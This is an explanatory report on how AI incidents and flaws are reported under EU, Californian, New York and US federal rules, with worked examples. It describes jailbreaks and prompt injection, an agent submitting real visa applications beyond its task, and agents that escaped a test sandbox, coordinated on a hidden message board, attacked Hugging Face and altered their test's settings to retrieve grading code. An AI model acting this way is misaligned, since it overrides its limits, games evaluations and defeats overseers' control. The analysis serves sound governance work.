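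Whether a user manipulated the system matters for deciding whom to punish and who should pay. Reporting every manipulation would also be impractical, because an authority that received a report every time someone got a chatbot to swear would soon stop reading them. A threshold based on harm would avoid this problem, regardless of who caused the incident. EU law similarly requires drug makers to report harmful reactions even when they result from misuse or abuse, and people don't generally treat such a report as an admission that the drug was badly made.

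A better approach is to require developers to report incidents that users provoked and to record the provocation on the form. An exemption would reward developers for blaming users, often before they had investigated. xAI could have claimed such an exemption on the Wednesday after Grok's posts by citing its owner's remarks about user manipulation.

### How the rules treat manipulation

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA do not treat an AI system's actions as primarily control incidents when an attacker directed them, as with the payment prompted by hidden text in an invoice. They apply the same rule to models in which someone has deliberately hidden a backdoor.

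Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues for distinguishing jailbreaks from cases where an agent crosses a boundary by itself. The two may produce similar headlines, but in the second case nobody told the system to do it. Hoefer's example is an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. Better filters against hostile instructions would not have helped, because nobody had given the model such instructions.

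The distinction is useful for diagnosis, but one incident can have both causes. Suppose hidden text tells an agent to send a file to an outsider, and the agent also switches off a monitor that is in its way. The attacker directed the theft, but perhaps not the sabotage. If the developer classifies the whole event as "prompt injection", the record would omit the more worrying possibility that the agent disabled the monitor without being told to.

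An event that is not a control incident can still be reportable as another kind of incident. The agencies point to the existing US definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers threats to the confidentiality or integrity of information. A prompt injection that steals data would normally qualify. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force set up in autumn 2026, is also looking at jailbreaks, according to Hoefer, and has put an official in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents.

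The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not exclude events caused by manipulation. An event can qualify if an AI system directly or indirectly led to one of the listed harms, regardless of who wrote the input. For example, someone might hide text in a web page telling chatbots to quadruple the dose of a fever syrup, and a child who receives that dose might end up in hospital. If the chatbot is a high-risk system, the event can still be a serious incident despite the attacker's involvement. US agencies, by contrast, would not class it as a control incident.

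China goes further with a 2023 measure that requires providers of generative AI to report both unlawful content and users' misuse to the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that grades AI companies on safety.

### Flaw reports and incident reports

The man who jailbroke the pharmacy's chatbot for fun hurt nobody, but the pharmacy would still want to know how he did it. He could help by sending a flaw report, which documents a weakness, rather than an incident report, which documents harm that has happened. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy about a system's safety, security or other undesirable effects. The policy can be unwritten, and the flaw need not have hurt anyone yet.

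A flaw report should go quickly to whoever can repair the system, and its details may have to stay secret for a while. An incident report should go to an authority, and the developer has to preserve the evidence. The two are also connected, because if a researcher reports a flaw in March and it injures someone in June, the date of the flaw report may be the most important fact in the incident report.

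Companies have a reason to avoid receiving flaw reports. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites a warning from legal scholars that a written record of known risks could help someone prove negligence later. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, including requests for step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The lack of a further reply could reflect fear of liability, but it could just as well be that nobody was checking the inbox.

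Many AI vendors have no proper channel for such reports. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that only 16% of vendors said which AI problems they would accept reports about. 44% did not mention AI, and 39% either dismissed reports about AI or had no way to receive them. Vendors tended to focus on technical weaknesses, although most real incidents involved unsafe content.

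Shayne Longpre, Ruth Appel and colleagues proposed a remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes its three parts: a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a centre to coordinate disclosure across the industry. Researchers need the protection because testing a safeguard often breaks the terms of use, so those who report a flaw may lose their account or face a lawsuit.

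Longpre and Zhu's team has now designed a form for reporting flaws. The team first compared 12 existing reporting systems, which had between seven and 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports. To identify the model, most asked only for its name, although developers told the team that they also needed the version and whether the person had used a website, an app or another company's product. The team's form has six required fields. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, and then whether someone with bad intentions could use it. A third question asks about child sexual abuse material and directs those cases to the proper authorities, since even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

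The form can produce one report for many recipients, but when it launched in July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). The form also doesn't produce filings for regulators, so a company could not use it to meet a legal duty.

### When several companies share a flaw

Models from different companies often have the same weaknesses because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. If a researcher tells only one company, that company can fix its model while its competitors' models remain vulnerable. Longpre and Zhu's team found little evidence that developers pass such reports on to rivals.

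Contracts can make this worse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers who find jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only if they sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. The agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company about a technique that works on both companies' systems. By contrast, in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* for security vulnerabilities, Anthropic asks researchers only to coordinate on timing and leaves them free to report similar flaws elsewhere. A separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has similarly open terms. Giving researchers more freedom to warn others about hacking than about biological weapons is hard to justify, unless the company fears that even revealing that a jailbreak exists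 is dangerous.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards against hacking. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt it to identify software vulnerabilities despite those safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related, less restricted model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

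Anthropic argued that other available models could do the same. It later found that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit. Fortune (2026) reported that officials maintained the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist Anthropic had shown the research to, said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the response seemed disproportionate to what the researchers had found.

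The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless requests more often. All users had lost access to the product for more than two weeks because of a flaw report with no known victim, and few reports of actual injuries have had that effect. Part of the problem was that there was no agreed way to rate the flaw's severity.

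### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic has since drafted a five-level scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 (information only) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores for four things: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. They can raise the level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

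If the technique gives attackers nothing beyond what existing tools offer, the flaw gets a 0 regardless of the other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe weakness in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner can find the weakness.

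This makes sense for one model at a time, but it could mislead when companies share a flaw. Suppose one technique unlocks the same dangerous ability in five companies' models. If each company measures its own model against the other four, all five might conclude that attackers gain little. Assessors could avoid this by comparing a jailbroken model with what the others do while their safeguards are working. Anthropic also has an interest in a scale on which Amazon's finding looks minor, though that doesn't make the scale wrong.

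### When to withhold the details

Publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed gives it to criminals, but keeping it secret permanently lets the company ignore it. Under a long-standing compromise in software security, researchers traditionally kept flaws from the public for a few months and could privately warn others at risk in the meantime. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has received reports, told the affected companies and published advisories once fixes were available.

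Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers could describe an AI jailbreak in general terms once the developer had fixed it or a set period had passed. The full prompts and harmful outputs would stay confidential. Governments and other affected developers would learn of the jailbreak immediately. An independent body would eventually run the process and grade the flaws, so companies would no longer grade their own.

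The set period before disclosure is essential because a jailbreak may never be completely fixed, so waiting for every affected company to finish could mean waiting forever. Unlike a software patch that closes a hole, a filter that blocks 99% of attempts still lets some through. And if a model's weights are public, people can keep running old copies whatever the developer does.

Secrecy also loses value once a technique is circulating. If hundreds of people are sharing a jailbreak online, the developer gains little by hiding it from customers, who could at least switch off the affected feature. Recipients of a flaw report therefore need to know whether the reporter has already published the flaw, yet Longpre and Zhu's team found that only two of the 12 reporting systems, CERT's and Google's, included that question.

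### What companies publish about misuse

Some developers regularly publish accounts of criminals and governments misusing their systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company says it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine, and stole over 300,000 identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Anthropic describes the group's methods and says that in every case in the report it strengthened its safeguards and shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate.

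These reports are useful to people defending computer networks. They also make it harder to assume that an account holder is to blame for misuse. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the company was one of the victims.

OpenAI publishes similar reports. The February 2026 edition covers romance scams, fake legal services and covert influence campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns*. Some of this misuse requires no jailbreak, since a scammer's request to translate a love letter looks like anyone else's. OpenAI also notes in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that an operation may use different AI models at different stages, so each developer sees only part of it.

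In January 2025, Google published an account of attempts to misuse Gemini. The Future of Life Institute listed it in a comparison that November but found no equivalent for Meta's frontier models, and xAI had not said whether it would publish one. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, but the institute could not establish how much they use it.

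None of these publications can show how common misuse is. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but the company can ban people for breaking any of its policies, including its rules on which countries may use Claude, so the total doesn't measure dangerous misuse. Readers can't tell from the cases or the total whether hacking with Claude doubled or halved over the year.

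The reports also concentrate on malicious users, so they leave out people like the mother who asked an honest question and got a dangerous answer. Companies choose when to publish them, so an operation that Anthropic stopped in December 2025 could first become public nine months later. Companies could make the reports far more informative by adding, for each area, the number of confirmed cases, the typical time between the first misuse and the ban, and how often an outsider noticed the misuse before the company did.

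## Which events must be reported

Companies decide what to include in their misuse reports, but a reporting law requires them to report any event that fits its definition. Definitions differ so widely between laws that a company could have to report a death under EU law but not under California's SB 53.

### The EU's serious incident

Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 defines the plain word "incident", as Sidhu and colleagues point out. The Act defines only a "serious incident". Under Article 3(49), this is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

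- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- (b) a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- (c) a breach of obligations in EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" matters for chatbots, which mostly cause harm through what people do with their answers. In the pharmacy case, the mother gave her daughter the syrup on the chatbot's advice, so the girl's injury would fall under (a). The word "irreversible" in (b) makes the definition narrower. Suppose an AI system that balances a city's power grid fails and the city loses power for six hours. The disruption is serious but reversible, so it might count only if it injured someone or ruined a lot of property.

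Many of these terms are vague, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from companies trying to build reporting procedures around them. The European Commission published draft guidance in September 2025. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the draft's criteria for harm to property include the property's significance and whether the damage is permanent. For environmental harm, the draft refers to existing EU directives, which presume irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems.

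The European Commission's consultation on its draft guidance for serious AI incidents closed on 7 November 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). In May 2026 the Commission's website still listed the guidance as a draft, so companies should treat its interpretations as provisional.

### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

A serious incident obliges a company to report only if Article 73 or Article 55 applies to it.

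Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report an incident to a national authority once they have established a causal link between it and their system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. For medical devices, the article limits reports to breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, category (c), because device law already requires manufacturers to report injuries. If the pharmacy's chatbot were a high-risk medical device, its developer would report the girl's overdose under the device rules.

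Article 73 has had little practical effect so far because the high-risk rules have been delayed. It is in a different chapter from the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but until those rules apply, it probably covers no systems.

Article 55 covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the article as requiring them to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

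Article 3(49) refers to the malfunction of an AI *system*, while Article 55 regulates providers of *models*. If a model behaves normally but the website around it fails, the model's provider could argue that Article 55 doesn't apply.

### The critical safety incident in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its definition depends on another term, "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also do one of three things:

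- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A critical safety incident is any of these four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
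2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to bring it out doesn't count.

Only the fourth can happen before anyone comes to harm.

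An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues note that the final version uses California's term and definition instead. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), SB 315 and the RAISE Act both take effect at the beginning of 2027 with essentially the same definition as California's.

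### Which developers the laws cover

California and New York regulate developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, such as single additions and multiplications. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25, a tenth of that. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For models that use only part of their network on each token, N counts only that part. A model with one trillion weights would pass the EU threshold after about 1.7 trillion tokens and the American one after about 17 trillion. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is subject to Article 55 but not to SB 53.

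SB 53 also counts computing used for later training, such as fine-tuning. If the developer of that model used another 6 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would become a frontier model.

In California, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, even if it falls below the other threshold, $500 million in annual revenue. Developers above that threshold have extra duties, such as regularly sending the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally.

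These thresholds leave out many companies whose products can hurt people. A start-up that trains a small model for a companion app, which is meant to act as a friend or partner, would be below both computing thresholds. If it instead builds the app on a frontier model, the duty to report falls on that model's developer, which may never hear of the harm.

### Definitions that create no duty

The OECD's definition of an AI incident does not create a duty to report. It resembles the EU's list but omits most of the qualifiers. An injury to health need not be serious, a disruption of infrastructure need not be irreversible, and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights also count. The definition covers development as well as use, so an accident in a laboratory can qualify.

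The US federal guidance on control incidents is also voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA define these incidents by an agent's uninstructed actions rather than by the harm that follows. The actions can occur in development, testing or use, and they don't have to affect anyone outside the company. The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. A control incident need not involve hacking. For example, an agent might move machinery without permission.

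The guidance also defines a control near-miss, an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. It would be a near-miss, for example, if an agent discovered an open network connection out of its test environment and started planning to use it, but staff shut it down first.

| Definition | Does it require actual harm? | Does it cover testing before release? | Who must report | Position in December 2026 |
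| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU serious incident, Article 73 | Yes | Only tests in real-world conditions | Providers of high-risk systems | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU serious incident, Article 55 | Yes | Disputed | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force |
| Critical safety incident, SB 53 | Yes, except for some deception by a model | Yes, except tests designed to elicit such deception | Frontier developers | In force |
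| Critical safety incident, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Developers above New York's thresholds | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| OECD AI incident | Yes; the OECD calls near misses hazards | Yes | Nobody | Common reference |
| Federal control incident | No | Yes | Nobody | Voluntary guidance |
| Federal control near-miss | No | Yes | Nobody | Voluntary guidance |

### Applying the definitions

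The next table applies the definitions to four events, assuming that the developer's model is above both computing thresholds and that the chatbot is not a high-risk system. The first three events are invented, though the suicide resembles cases now in the courts.

| Event | Article 73 | Article 55 | SB 53 and RAISE Act | OECD | Federal guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A suicide after long conversations with a chatbot | No | Yes, if the chatbot contributed | No | AI incident, if the chatbot contributed | Neither term fits |
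| A jailbreak that yields dangerous but public information, with no victim | No | No | No | A hazard at most | Neither term fits |
| A leak of private chats | No | Possibly | No | AI incident | Control incident only if an agent leaked them uninstructed |
| The break-in at Hugging Face | No | Disputed | Probably not | Probably an AI incident | Control incident |

Suppose a teenager in Lyon dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot. Article 3(49)(a) covers deaths, so the provider has to report this one under Article 55 if the chatbot led to it, even indirectly. But the provider is the first to judge whether the chatbot did, and a company that blames the user, as OpenAI did in the Raine family's lawsuit, may sincerely conclude that it has nothing to report.

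SB 53 would not cover the death even if the company accepted full blame. Nobody stole the model's weights, and a chatbot that gives harmful answers in an ordinary conversation has not escaped its developer's control in any usual sense. The death also does not count as a catastrophic risk. Even sixty such deaths would not qualify, because they would be separate incidents in which the model had not helped make a weapon, committed an attack or evaded control.

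A student jailbreaks a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison that toxicology textbooks also describe, then posts a screenshot. No law in the table requires a report, since nobody has come to harm. If a stranger then uses the recipe to kill a neighbour, Article 55 could apply, because the chatbot has indirectly led to a death. SB 53 would still exclude the event, because its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. On that wording, SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to report the event even if the recipe killed 60 people at once and the deaths were widely publicised. The exclusion makes some sense in a law about what frontier models add to existing dangers.

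The federal guidance doesn't cover this jailbreak either, because the user directed the model to give the answer.

Suppose a software fault shows 20,000 people's private conversations to strangers. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so the leak could fall under Article 3(49)(c). However, that category requires a breach of a legal obligation, and the EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that unauthorised access to data does not by itself prove that a company's security was inadequate. The provider might also argue that the fault was in its website rather than its model. Data protection law separately requires companies to report such leaks, so the authorities would probably hear of it anyway, though the AI Office might not.

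SB 53's definition does not cover a leak of conversations, however many people it exposes. American data-breach laws may apply, depending on what the conversations contain. The leak would also fit the existing federal definition of a cybersecurity incident.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking skills. No member of the public was using the agents.

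The test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased OpenAI model. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), the models escaped a sealed test environment without anyone telling them to, found previously unknown software flaws, and used these with stolen passwords to enter Hugging Face's servers.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents built on the others' work on 19 July to run commands on OpenAI's research computers. They changed the test's settings and retrieved its private grading code.

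OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July and published a full report on 26 August. According to *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, staff had noticed abnormal communication between agents during testing in May but let training continue.

This was plainly a control incident. It probably meets the OECD's definition too, if the damage to Hugging Face's systems counts as harm to property.

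SB 53 is harder to apply. The developer lost control of its models, but nobody died or suffered a bodily injury, so the third category doesn't apply. A cyberattack without human oversight can count as a catastrophe under the law, but the damage here would have had to exceed $1 billion. The fourth category is the closest fit. Agents that use a hidden message board and alter the settings of their own test may well be subverting their developer's controls. The exception for tests might not help OpenAI, because it had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. An authority would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met California's definition.

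### Whether OpenAI had to report it in Europe

OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to, for two unrelated reasons.

The break-in happened in a test, and Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Huxiu's analysis adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before then, so Article 55's duties may never apply to them. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly doesn't cover testing and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

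The Commission says the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement, including before its release (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). A Commission official told Euronews that the AI Office won't enforce the Act against testing itself, but will if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews noted that Hugging Face operates worldwide and that the break-in affected customers in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also argues that the Act may cover models never released to the public.

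The official's argument is sensible policy, but the text of the Act gives it little support. The Act's duties apply to placing a product on a market, which is different from affecting one. Article 2(8) does exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI planned this one.

The Commission has a better argument if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU, because the exemption covers testing before release and would be much harder to apply. Faegre Drinker describes only the other model as unreleased, but Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models reached the EU market.

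The other disagreement is about harm. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents like it may not be. Fischer and Presta say the break-in arguably fell outside the definition, because it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. They add that the Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but only in non-binding guidance.

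Category (c) could plausibly apply if the agents copied customers' details, and (d) could apply if the repairs cost enough. A company that had just discovered such a break-in would not know for some time whether either condition was met, so reporting was a prudent choice for OpenAI even if the law didn't require it.

OpenAI does not seem to report every such event. In May its agents used RubyGems, an online software registry, and independent researchers said the agents tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said the agents had done harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal report. Euractiv also said OpenAI had not reported that its agents turned a German-language website into a message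 board, and inferred that the company reads "serious incident" rather narrowly. Hennis (2026) says in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI did file a report about that website, but Hennis may have confused it with the report on Hugging Face.

The narrow reading is defensible if OpenAI's account of RubyGems is right, because harmless tasks don't lead to any of the four listed harms. The researchers say the agents tried to break into a service that programmers around the world rely on. Even if they are right, a failed attempt would probably not be a serious incident.

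### Near misses and everyday harm

Most of these laws require a report only after harm has happened. The father who noticed that the chatbot's dose didn't match the label on the bottle prevented an injury, so there was no incident to report. Even if the developer found 40 more wrong doses in its logs, it would owe no report under Article 55 or SB 53 if parents had ignored them all.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Hennis points out that it mentions near misses three times, while the Act never does. Signatories have to consider them when they identify systemic risks, reassess their safety frameworks and update the documents that describe a model's risks. They don't have to report near misses, however, because the Code's reporting commitment covers only serious incidents.

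California's provision on deceptive models is the main exception, and it covers a very small class of near misses. An incident in which a model disables a monitor by deceiving its developer might be reportable. If the model disabled the monitor openly, the incident would be reportable only if it resulted in death, injury or a catastrophe.

The American frontier laws also leave out most of the harm that ordinary chatbot users are likely to suffer. Lawmakers were worried about engineered pandemics and AI systems that escape control, so they set thresholds that a fatal overdose, a ruined business or a year of worsening delusions cannot meet. Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such escapes. Companies usually have to report everyday harm only if the product falls under other rules, such as the FDA's for medical devices.

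California has a separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243. As passed in 2025, it requires operators to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. The state would not learn from these counts whether any of those users died.

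## Deadlines, recipients and contents of a report

The main reporting rules differ in how long a company has to report, when that period starts and where it must send the report. Several of these rules can apply to the same event.

| Rule | Time for the first report | What starts the clock | Recipient | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2, 10 or 15 days | The provider becomes aware of the serious incident | National market surveillance authority | No practical effect until December 2027 |
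| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | The provider learns that its model was involved | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Applies to companies that signed |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The developer discovers the critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, the police or another suitable authority | In force |
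| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The developer determines, or has grounds to believe, that the incident happened | The state's DIGIT office; for imminent danger, the police or another suitable authority | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US securities rules | 4 business days | The company decides that a cybersecurity incident matters to investors | A public filing | In force for listed companies |
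| US state data-breach laws | Varies | Exposure of certain personal data | The people affected and, in some states, a regulator | In force in all 50 states |
| GDPR | 72 hours | The company becomes aware of a personal data breach | Data protection authority | In force |
| China's cybersecurity measures | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | The operator discovers a sufficiently serious incident | Cyberspace and other authorities | In force since November 2025 |

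### High-risk systems in the EU

Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, providers report incidents to the authority that enforces product safety in the country where the incident happened. A provider must report immediately once it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did. It must report no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident, even if it is still looking for the cause. After a death, the limit is 10 days, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system was responsible. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several member states.

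EU law on medical devices uses the same limits of 2, 10 and 15 days, but its 10-day limit also covers an unexpected serious decline in someone's health. If the pharmacy's chatbot were a medical device, its developer might therefore have 10 days rather than 15 to report the girl's overdose.

The hospital doctor telephoned the pharmacy (the deployer) rather than the developer (the provider). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives a deployer 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident. The deployer must then also tell the importer or distributor and the authority. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. Under the Act, the reporting deadline can also run from when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, "where applicable". On one reading, if the pharmacy ignored the doctor's call for a week,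 the developer would have only eight days left to report.

A provider that doesn't have all the facts can send an incomplete first report. It must then investigate, but it has to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Under the draft guidance, alterations include software updates and configuration changes to the components involved. The pharmacy's developer rewrote the chatbot's standing instructions on the first day to protect other children, but under Article 73 it should have told the authority first. The Act requires notice, not permission, so this needn't delay an urgent repair for long.

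It is not entirely clear whether the postponement of the high-risk rules also delays Article 73. The postponement covers a different chapter of the Act, so Article 73 probably still applies from its original date, 2 August 2026. But nobody is likely to owe a report under it until the rules that make a system high-risk apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, the Act exempts most systems already on the market until their design changes significantly.

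The delay gives the European Commission time to finish its guidance. The Act required the guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft on 26 September. Several passages in the draft have an ellipsis in square brackets in place of an example, and a sentence about when to contact the bodies that certify products is unfinished, ending at a colon.

A high-risk system may also fall under older reporting laws. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. If the provider of a system for a listed use already has equivalent duties, Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. One of the Commission's examples is a system that rations electricity during shortages and cuts off poor districts first because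 it uses a proxy for household income. The operator would report the power cut under the older laws and the discrimination under the AI Act.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 55, which covers the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, requires reports "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. Commitment 9 of the voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines. According to act legal, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for a breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

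The Code's five-day limit is odd because it applies to cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention. The limit seems to cover events like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, but some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover such events at all.

The first report has to include seven things, as far as the company knows them:

- when the incident began and ended
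- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the evidence of the model's involvement
- the company's response
- anything the company recommends that the authorities do

The company can provide its root cause analysis later, along with any related patterns it has found, including data on near misses. The analysis has to describe the inputs, the outputs and any way someone got round the safeguards, including any jailbreak. The company sends an updated report every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It keeps the records for at least five years.

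Suppose the pharmacy's developer has signed the Code and its model is capable enough for Article 55 to apply. The mother asks about the syrup on 3 November 2026, and the developer learns of the overdose on 5 November. It must send its first report by 20 November. If it files on that day, an interim report is due by 18 December. If it resolves the incident on 10 January 2027, its final report is due by 11 March, four months after the girl went to hospital. This schedule seems reasonable, as long as the first report contains enough information for the AI Office to warn other companies that use the same search tool.

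The Commission issued a separate form for these reports on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes the form as a way for companies to show that they comply with Article 55. According to act legal, one would expect such a form to have a field showing whether a report is initial, interim or final.

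### California and New York

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it, according to the text on CounselStack, a legal database. Deception by a model counts as such an incident only if it demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so a company whose staff still disagree about whether it does could say that it has not yet discovered an incident.

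The start of New York's 72-hour reporting period is harder to delay. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the period begins when the developer determines that an incident happened or learns facts that establish a reasonable belief that it did. A developer subject to both laws will probably follow New York's deadline from January, since the two states define an incident in essentially the same way and reporting to one 12 days after the other would look strange.

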